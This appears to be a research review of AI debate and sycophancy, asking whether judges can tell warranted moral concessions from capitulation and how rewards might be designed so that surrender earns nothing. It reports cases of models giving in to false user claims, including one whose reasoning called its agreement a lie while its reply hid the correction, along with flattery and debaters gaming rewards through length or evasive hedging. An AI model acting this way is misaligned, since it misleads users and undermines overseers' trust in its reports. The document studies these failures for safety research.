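How often GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round depended heavily on who spoke first. They agreed almost 90% of the time when GPT-4.1 saw Claude's verdict before giving its own, 66% when they answered at the same time, and only about 40% when Claude spoke second. So GPT-4.1 rarely abandoned a verdict it had already given, but was very likely to adopt Claude's if it hadn't yet given one. The merits of the dilemma don't depend on who speaks first, so some of this agreement probably had little to do with the reasons. GPT-4.1 might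 therefore look stubborn in a debate where both sides commit to an answer at the start, but too quick to yield in one where it answers second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told models that answered at the same time to give agreement more weight. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini. The share of discussions that ended in agreement rose by only 1 to 10 percentage points, partly because the two models sometimes conceded to each other at the same time and so swapped verdicts.

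## Can judges tell a warranted moral concession from an unwarranted one?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would show judges warranted and unwarranted concessions from moral debates and count how often the judges told them apart. The nearest studies measure either an easier task, such as noticing that a model has conceded, or a related question, such as whether people think better of an adviser who agrees with them.

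The debate about the promise to the dying friend shows why this is hard. After the life-saving objection, one debater might reply, "A life can outweigh a promise, so I need to explain why a modest benefit can't." Another might reply, "A life can outweigh a promise, so I withdraw my view." Both give the same reason and both sound open-minded, but the second concedes too much. To see that, a judge has to use the philosophical standards for revising a belief to work out how much of the view the objection defeats.

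### Noticing that a debater has conceded

Conceding language is easy to label. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which is about essays on public issues, tags a paragraph as a concession if it grants that an opposing view has real force or partial truth. One of its examples calls an emotional reaction understandable, then says that charging pre-teens as adults is fundamentally unjust. This paragraph fits the label even though the writer has given nothing up, so a judge that rewarded every paragraph with the label would often be rewarding politeness.

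AI judges can also spot outright surrender fairly reliably when they know the right answer. In *SPINE*, the benchmark with a persistent and mistaken AI user, Claude Sonnet 5 graded each reply from 0 (asserting the user's false claim as a general truth) to 4 (firmly holding the correct position). A grade of 2 meant that the model kept its general position but made a soft or conditional concession. A person who labelled 100 replies without seeing the grades agreed with the judge 88% of the time about whether the model had collapsed.

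That check didn't cover the intermediate grades, which are for partial concessions. The judge was also given the false claim and its correction with each reply, so it never had to decide whether the user's objection was valid. In an ethics debate, some objections are good, and a judge using this rubric would mark down every concession to them.

Some of the surrenders in *SPINE* would look like honest changes of mind to anyone who read only the reply. In one conversation, a user insisted that stoplights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that they detect metal and held out for several turns, then agreed. In its written reasoning, it called that agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of the reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the surrenders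 they analysed.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) comes closer to judging whether a concession is warranted. Its AI adjudicator reads each challenge and reply, then rules that the critique is valid, the rebuttal is valid, or the matter is unresolved. It doesn't see the debaters' personas, and it applies a system of logic and a system of ethics, each with its own weight. A ruling of "critique valid" would give a debater some support for conceding. But a Kantian adjudicator and a utilitarian one could rule differently on the promise, and the three verdicts don't specify how much of a position a valid critique defeats.

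### Judges who are party to the dispute

People tend to rate an adviser more highly when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of r/AmITheAsshole had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. The participants didn't know about the readers' verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

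Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming model's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. In the live conversations, the affirming model left them feeling 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than the critical model did. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

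Participants often called the affirming models "objective," "fair" or "honest," and those who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. Telling judges to reward fairness may therefore not help much, because a judge can sincerely mistake agreement for fairness. A neutral tone does not help either. Cheng and colleagues compared warm replies with machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how right participants felt.

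All of these participants were judging a reply about their own conduct, or conduct they imagined to be theirs, so they resemble a debater grading its opponent's concessions. A debate judge normally has less at stake. But many judges have their own view on a moral question, and if a debater moves toward that view, the judge gets some of the same satisfaction and may approve of the concession for that reason. The preference would probably be weaker than in these experiments, but nobody has measured it. Even a weaker preference would matter in training, because biased comparisons of this kind teach a reward model to favour agreement.

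The experiments also compared only full approval with disapproval. They included no reply such as "you were right to be annoyed but wrong to shout," which is what a limited concession usually looks like. Cheng and colleagues considered adding a neutral reply but found that people often took such replies as approval. A judge might similarly take a debater's silence on a point as agreement.

The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be part of why they were so persuasive. This finding is more encouraging for debate, because the judge hears the other side's perspective from the opposing debater even if the first debater leaves it out.

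### Judges who are onlookers

Research on persuasion offers some evidence about audiences with no personal stake. It compares one-sided messages, which give only the speaker's case, with two-sided messages, which also raise arguments against it. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The popular summary *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* reports that two-sided messages were more persuasive, but that this depended heavily on how the speaker handled the opposing view.

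*Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages that raised an objection and refuted it were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, and then by messages that raised an objection without refuting it. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages.

A warranted concession looks like the least persuasive kind, because the speaker leaves the objection unanswered. Suppose a debater says, "Some people would break a promise to save a life, but that is a special case." The debater has mentioned the objection only to dismiss it, but an audience may find this more convincing than an admission that the debater can't yet say what makes the case special. Judges who score debaters on how convincing they are could therefore reward the appearance of having considered the other side and penalise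 an honest admission.

The effect is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices and found that the average differences were statistically significant but slight. The studies measured whether messages persuaded people, and a judge told to credit good concessions might behave differently. The writer of a message can also choose whether to raise an objection, while a debater's opponent will raise it anyway.

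This order seems to conflict with the finding by Freeborn and colleagues that conceding was the best predictor of a changed mind on r/ChangeMyView. The results may differ because of who received the concession. On the forum, writers concede to the same person who decides whether their reply was persuasive, whereas the audience for a two-sided message usually isn't the one being conceded to. Perhaps a concession mainly wins over the person who receives it, in which case a judge with no side in the dispute would be less inclined to overrate capitulation. This is only a guess, since the two lines of research differ in many other ways.

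Onlookers can still be poor at telling good arguments from bad ones, especially if they never learn the answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, some advisers were always right and others always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for advisers that had always been wrong. When participants didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%.

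Judges of moral debates never see the correct answer, so a judge who keeps approving bad concessions gets no sign that anything is wrong and has no reason to become stricter. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success, of those they examined. An adviser arguing for a true answer had an advantage only when the participant was already confident of their own answer. People who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard resisted best, so the choice of judges could make some difference.

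These participants weren't fully neutral, since they had already committed to an answer. In one of their conversations, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to argue for a correct answer, and the participant accepted it. That concession was unwarranted even though the participant ended up with the correct answer, so checking the final answer isn't enough to tell whether a concession was warranted.

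### AI judges comparing two answers

AI models are somewhat better at weighing two answers side by side than at defending one against a user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects, using questions on which a model disagreed with another model and exactly one of them was right. Either a user presented the second model's answer to the first as a rebuttal, or the first model saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one.

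The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column assumes that half of the original answers were right, which is roughly the share in the study, and that models never switched to a third option. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% | 62% |
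| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| Rebuttal with the answer only, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% | 58% |
| "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 59% |

Models switched answers less often as judges than under a full rebuttal, but they were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, so they ended up right only slightly more often. Almost all of the improvement came from two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout. For each of the other six, the gap between the rate of correcting wrong answers and the rate of giving up right ones changed by less than 4 points in either direction. GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge than under a full rebuttal.

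A debate judge is in roughly the side-by-side position, since it reads both cases and nobody is pressing it to change its own answer. That should protect it from some of the pressure on the debaters. But 62% is a weak result for questions with a definite answer, even if they were ones on which models disagreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Kim and Khashabi also checked whether models switched when the other answer was better argued. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments out of 25 for 319 of the disagreements. When a model had switched, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it hadn't, its own original argument scored 2.6 points higher. Within each group, though, the gap typically varied by 6 or 7 points around the average. Models switched more often when the rebuttal was better, but they also accepted many worse rebuttals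 and rejected many better ones.

Their conversation logs suggest that capitulation is hard to detect from its wording. Older models often apologised when they backed down, but these models seldom did. Instead, they distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. A judge looking for a quick "you're right" could miss the capitulation because the model presents a fresh argument for the new view.

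### Rewarding a model for good moral arguments

If judges can recognise good moral arguments, rewarding those arguments might also make a model less likely to give in to pressure. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind by training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write better moral arguments, with the model itself as the judge.

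The 156 dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that each dilemma, as encoded, was a real conflict in which a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers each time, then compared every pair of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with an adjustment for length.

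The judge considered 15 aspects of argument quality before choosing a winner. One was whether the argument rebutted the counter-arguments a reader could anticipate, but none was whether it admitted that a counter-argument was good. The rubric therefore favored refutation, as the audiences in the persuasion research did.

Before training the model, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its judgments with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. The model agreed with people 93.3% of the time when they clearly preferred one argument, but only 55.0% of the time, little better than chance, when they rated the two about equally. These figures exclude the third of pairs on which the model called a tie or changed its choice when the order of the arguments changed.

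People barely prefer one argument to the other in the close pairs, so missing their preference is weak evidence against a judge. A much larger model, Gemma-4 31B, scored only 57.1% on these pairs, though it reached a consistent verdict far more often. But a warranted concession and an unwarranted one can be this close, as the two replies about the promise are. The ratings also measured general argument quality, so even the 93.3% score doesn't show that the judge could recognise a good moral concession.

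After training, the model weighed fewer points against its own conclusion and more often told people what they ought to do. It used "must" and "should" much more, and "because" less, on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first. Concessive wording also declined. Depending on the ethical standpoint, "though" and "although" became 11% to 39% less common, and phrases such as "even if" became 30% to 50% less common.

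The researchers then gave the model three tests not used in training. The first checked whether its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas changed when the two options swapped places. The second used posts from ELEPHANT, the benchmark that measures moral sycophancy by telling a conflict from both sides. In the third, the model had to give the moral of a fable. The table also shows results for the untrained model when given four worked examples chosen to discourage the fault in question.

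| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

The trained model was more decisive and more consistent, but it sided with whoever told the story about as often as before, and it took the user's description of the problem for granted slightly more often. For example, someone might ask how to make a friend apologise and get advice that never considers whether the friend did anything wrong.

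A model can use fewer conceding words, such as "although", and still base a confident verdict on whatever the user has told it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the model did this, since a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs a starting premise and can most easily find one in the prompt. A developer who treated conceding phrases as a sign of capitulation would have thought that this training made the model firmer.

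The opposite mistake is also possible. Writers often use phrases such as "even if" when they take an objection seriously, so a model that has stopped using them may have become worse at making limited concessions. The study didn't test this, because nobody raised objections to the model's answers.

One kind of sycophancy can also fall while another rises. The worked examples cut moral sycophancy from 45.3% to 26.8%, but the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose to 29.0%. A judge that checked only whether the model sided with the narrator would have seen a large improvement.

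Judges also disagree about what counts as accepting a framing. The small model flagged 5.2% of the replies it gave before training, while the 31B model flagged 54.3% of the same replies. Both found that the rate rose after training, so the direction is fairly secure. The larger model also flagged nearly everything the smaller one did, which suggests it was applying a stricter standard. But a reward needs a standard, and these two judges from the same family would have given opposite scores to about half of the replies. Nobody compared either judge with human judgments on this measure.

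The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one in which training also shaped the model's private reasoning, were slightly more sycophantic than the main version. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the model with a separate, fixed judge, so a better judge might have produced a different result. They also rewarded good arguments in general. Rewarding good concessions might work better, but the judges would have to tell warranted concessions from unwarranted ones, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

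### Judges who start with a view

Debate is supposed to help judges who start out mistaken, and with human judges it sometimes does. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single adviser gave no such improvement. The researchers had arranged for about half of the 507 participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more reliable. Overall, 61% of post-debate judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

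Confidence may be a worse guide on moral questions, where people can be certain because they feel strongly. The debaters in these experiments had to keep to their assigned sides, so the judges never evaluated a concession. Still, the results suggest that people can set aside a mistaken initial view when they hear both sides, which they would need to do to judge concessions fairly.

AI judges were less flexible. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic in its instructions, its accuracy rose from 91% before the debate to 93% after it. When they gave it a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. It seems to have used the debate to confirm the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when given a false belief, but its accuracy still only rose from 4% to 20%. A model may be less likely to abandon a belief it was instructed to hold than one it already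 had.

Adding judges helped only in some arrangements. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The judges who were right had been more confident beforehand, so lower confidence doesn't explain the difference. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where 11% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer and 28% of those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. AI judges can thus capitulate to one another, just as debaters can. Human judges did best when they voted without discussion, which raised accuracy from 43% to 63%.

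*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest study of judging on moral questions. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions after reading a description of a judge whose views opposed their own, and they tended to take that judge's side. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned views and was told to be objective, so the study shows how debaters respond to a bias they expect but not whether a biased judge would have rewarded them.

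The real judge may have had its own bias. It picked the same side of a given dilemma in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing. Some of that consistency is reasonable, since one side of a dilemma can be stronger, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. A judge like this would tend to see a concession toward its own view as warranted and one away from it as weakness. When debaters took turns, it also favoured whoever spoke second. Such a judge may overrate an objection that comes last and goes unanswered, and so overrate the case for conceding.

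The study also found that models won more often when they argued for what they already believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated those against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. One possible explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs and so favoured conclusions it already accepted. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments.

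A well-written concession is weak evidence that the debater is sincere. A debater that abandons its view to suit the judge could argue more clearly for its new position than it ever did for the old one. A judge that scored concessions by how well the debater explained them might give that debater full marks.

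## How could concessions be scored so that surrender earns nothing?

Judges can mistake a fluent surrender for an honest change of mind, so giving every concession the same reward is risky. Some alternatives would make the judge's task easier, and others would leave concessions out of the score. The evidence for these alternatives comes from science questions, software and mathematics, because nobody seems to have tried them in moral debates.

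### Matched objections

One untested design takes two objections to the same position, one sound and one defective, and gives each to a separate copy of the debater so that neither copy can compare them. The debater gains a point for conceding to the sound objection and loses a point for conceding to the defective one. The table shows how four debaters would score on ten such pairs.

| Debater | Concedes to sound objections | Concedes to defective objections | Flat reward | Difference | Difference, bad concessions count double |
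|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes to everything | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Yields readily | 9 | 8 | 17 | 1 | −7 |
| Selective | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Never concedes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flat reward gives the debater that yields readily more than twice as many points as the selective one. Subtracting bad concessions from good ones gives the first debater 1 point and the selective one 5. Conceding everything and never conceding both earn nothing, so the rule doesn't favour stubbornness. A developer who worried more about surrender might count bad concessions double, as in the last column. The debater that yields readily would then score higher by never conceding, so a heavy penalty could make it stubborn.

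The developer can score concessions without knowing whether to keep the promise to the dying friend, since an objection to a mistaken view can still be defective. But someone has to label which objections are defective. Models also seem to be somewhat selective already about when they concede, which training could build on. Those that Kim and Khashabi tested gave up right answers less often than wrong ones.

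Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, came closest to testing such a reward. They challenged two small Qwen models' answers to science questions, awarding 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and deducting 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. Before training, the larger model corrected 2.8% of all its answers when challenged and changed 2.7% from right to wrong. After training with this reward, those rates were 8.1% and 1.7%. Training that rewarded only the correctness of the final answer raised both rates from their starting levels by about one percentage point.

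The full system added a separate model that chose the final answer after the exchange. Corrections rose to 13.5%, but changes from right to wrong answers also rose, to 4.6%, which was higher than before training. Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4 made the model correct fewer wrong answers and abandon more right ones.

This method needs an answer key. The challenges were also stock phrases without arguments, and the models got better at rechecking their own work, which isn't the same as telling a sound objection from a flawed one.

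### Who decides that an objection is defective?

Philosophers often disagree about whether an objection succeeds. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as lying and friendship. They and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples. Any two raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.38, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong, the counterexample was a mother telling a child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted it.

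The raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus, as a judge, accepted 60%. If Opus labelled the objections in a debate, the debater might earn points for many concessions that trained philosophers would consider unwarranted.

Random labelling errors would weaken the reward without reversing it. If a fifth of the labels for each kind of objection were wrong, the selective debater's expected score would fall from 5 to (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 5 = 3, and conceding to everything would still earn 0. Errors that favour polished objections would do more damage, because the debater would earn points for conceding to objections because they were polished.

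A developer could rely less on raters by planting the defects, for example by breaking the logic of a sound objection. But obvious errors make the test too easy. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first errors planted in psychology papers were so basic that AI models mastered the test immediately, and better errors required deleting text as well as changing it. Subtle defects are harder to confirm. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) planted some in research proposals, and two validators agreed on what the defect targeted in only 65.6% of cases.

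Models may also find planted errors easier to catch than natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks by an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of the errors that researchers planted in answers to database queries. The full scoring system held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

The sound and defective objections must also use the same pattern of argument, or the debater can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the flaw. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found this problem in software that detects fallacies. One detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in a standard test, but 58.9% of valid arguments written to use the same patterns as the fallacies. For example, a valid argument might cite a climatologist about the climate where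 the fallacy cited a talk-show host.

In the promise example, the two objections in a matched pair could start from the same premise. The sound objection would be "You would break a promise to save a life, so consequences can sometimes outweigh a promise." The defective one would be "You would break a promise to save a life, so you should break this one to do somewhat more good." A debater that conceded whenever someone mentioned saving a life would score zero on this pair.

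Planted errors in logic or fact can't cover all of ethics, though. "Helping several strangers a little matters more than keeping faith with one friend" contains no logical mistake, and people with different moral views will disagree about whether it is a good objection. A debater trained only on planted errors might still surrender to a well-constructed argument with a dubious value premise. Developers could train only on pairs that raters with opposing moral views agree on, but that would leave out many of the hardest cases.

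### Recorded grounds

A debater could also write down its claims and its confidence in them before it hears the objection. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this on five Gemini models without training them. Before reading a user's reply, the model privately lists its main claims, the evidence for each and a confidence from 0 to 1. It then works out which claims the reply bears on and leaves the others unchanged.

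If the model's confidence in a claim is at least 0.5, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking what went wrong. If the complaint names a specific fault, the model checks for it and changes the work only if it finds an error. When its confidence is below 0.5, the model fixes the claim if the complaint is specific, and may ask a question first if the complaint is vague.

The debater with the promise might record 80% confidence that it should keep the promise and 40% confidence that consequences never count against a promise. If the opponent said only "you're wrong", the debater would ask for a reason. But if the opponent raised the life-saving case, the debater could drop the second claim and still conclude that it should keep the promise.

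In Bui's first test, models reviewed code and then received a complaint that named no failing case. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that the code met a requirement when they lacked the record, and 0.02%, or one in 6,130, when they had it. A model that ignored every complaint would do just as well on that measure, so a smaller test on reports and calculations is more informative. It had 75 trials in which the user wrongly criticised a good draft, and 25 in which the user correctly criticised a flawed one.

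When models wrote the record before reading the complaint, they spoiled 12.0% of the good drafts, down from 54.7% without it. They fixed 92% of the flawed drafts, compared with 96% without the record, a difference of one draft. Writing the same record after reading the complaint reduced the share of spoiled drafts only to 45.3%. Bui attributes this smaller drop to the model having already begun to rationalise the critic's view.

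Bui also uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good work kept and the share of flawed work fixed. This is the matched-objection score on a different scale. On these drafts, it rose from about 71% to 90%. Instructions to stand firm don't have the same effect. On difficult exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints, stronger instructions made models reject more of both. Recording claims did as well as or better than the best of these instructions for every model tested.

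The method needs no answer key, but it works best when the model's confidence is based on a real check, such as a passing test. Models without tools often responded to requests for evidence with filler such as "checked manually". On some finance questions, smaller models kept their wrong calculations after a helpful hint. A debater can't run a test on a moral claim, so its record may contain little more than a first opinion and a confidence number, and that record could make the debater stubborn.

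He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) offer a way to look for such stubbornness without an answer key in *Martingale Score*. If a reasoner responds properly to evidence, its starting confidence shouldn't predict which way its view will move. They fit a straight line to changes in confidence against starting confidence, and a positive slope means views tend to harden. When models reasoned step by step about posts from r/ChangeMyView, the average slope was 0.10, compared with 0.04 on forecasting questions. A model that began at 90% therefore shifted about 4 points further upward at each step than one that began at 50%.

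A debater that gave in to every opponent should show a negative slope, because its confidence would fall most on the views it held most strongly. However, one that changed its views at random could score close to zero. He et al. suggest using the score in training but didn't try it.

Bui didn't reward the records either. If they were rewarded, a debater might give every claim 50% so that it could later justify either conceding or holding firm. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could state their confidence in each point, and that opponents could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated its confidence. That would discourage bluffing, but it would encourage hedging unless the judge also penalised vague positions.

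### Scoring only the original answer

In Google DeepMind's mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues have the judge rule only on the solver's original answer, so the solver can't earn anything by surrendering later. In the main version, the solver never replies to the critic. The researchers keep only the solver's first response when they deploy the model, so the critic is there to make the training signal more accurate.

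Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on known answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic as training continued, but fell without it.

The debate training itself used no answer key. Mathematics is an easier case than ethics, though, partly because each problem has one right answer that the judge can try to work out independently, and the judge in this experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones.

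Known answers also let the researchers notice when training went wrong. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. In a moral debate, developers would have seen Bob winning but might not have known whether the objections were any good.

A debater could game this design on moral questions by giving an answer too vague to attack. In the main version, Alice has no reason to become stubborn because the exchange ends after the criticism. But when the researchers weakened the judge and added a rebuttal, Alice used the rebuttal to accuse Bob in bold type and capital letters. The same model plays both Alice and Bob, and Bob's learned habit of not conceding could carry over to ordinary conversations. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether it does.

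### Reasoned concessions

Another untested proposal is to reward a concession only if the debater names the premise it is giving up and says what remains of its view. The debater with the promise might say, "I withdraw the claim that consequences never count. I still think a modest benefit isn't enough, but I can't yet say where the line falls." The judge could check whether the debater had relied on that premise and whether its remaining view still made sense. The judge would not need an answer key, but would have to decide whether the objection defeats the premise.

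Elasky and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding critics for checks that could turn out to be wrong, such as a specific counterexample to a piece of code, rather than for general disagreement.

A debater could game the rule by conceding a point its conclusion doesn't need, much like the polite concessions in the essays that *Argument Collapse* labels. Requiring the debater to list its premises in advance would help, but the debater could then include a weak premise to concede later.

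A debater could also keep its view by adding an exception for every objection. Drucker and Mahowald had models repair their definitions over 50 rounds of counterexamples. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. A word limit would discourage this, as would asking the debater to apply its revised view to a new case.

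A fluent model could probably name a premise to give up in response to any objection, however bad. So developers could combine this rule with matched objections. The debater would earn credit for naming the right premise after a sound objection and lose credit for giving one up after a defective objection. The judge should also be a separate, fixed model. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model that judged its own arguments, the share of test pairs on which it reached no consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

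The rule could still make debaters stubborn, because a debater may recognise a good objection before it can say which premise is wrong. If it earns nothing for admitting that the objection is good, it may defend its position instead.

### Paying nothing for concessions

Developers could allow concessions without rewarding them. Existing debates often forbid them, and Carro and colleagues also told their debaters that winning was the primary objective. But lifting the ban wouldn't make a zero-sum debate neutral towards concession, since a debater that conceded the main question would lose. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* addresses this by penalising a failed defence more than a concession. That penalty can also make an honest debater give up too soon.

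Another option is to keep the debate competitive and ask for admissions separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to admit, in a second output, to misbehaviour in its main answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers say they reward this confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned. A debater could likewise argue its side, then privately report which objections it thought had succeeded. This would be harder to check than a confession of misbehaviour, because the judge can't see whether the debater found an objection convincing.

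In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) reward a model for honest answers without an answer key or a concession bonus. They sample several replies to the same true-or-false question, which includes the user's opinion. Each reply contains an answer and a prediction of how often the other replies will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of replies say "true" but the prediction in every reply was 20%. Then "true" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "false" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. Each reply also earns more for a more accurate prediction.

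Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, sycophantic answers earn less reward on average than honest ones in a large enough group. In their experiment, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward only compares the model's replies with each other, so it doesn't measure whether an objection is sound. The figures also don't show whether the model would still accept a good objection. This matters because, in a study by Ma and colleagues, training against sycophancy made some models worse at accepting correction.

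Even if developers don't reward concessions, they could use matched objections as a test, giving a debater the same ten pairs before and after training to see whether it had become more selective about conceding. As long as the results didn't affect its reward, the debater would have no incentive to learn the test's quirks.
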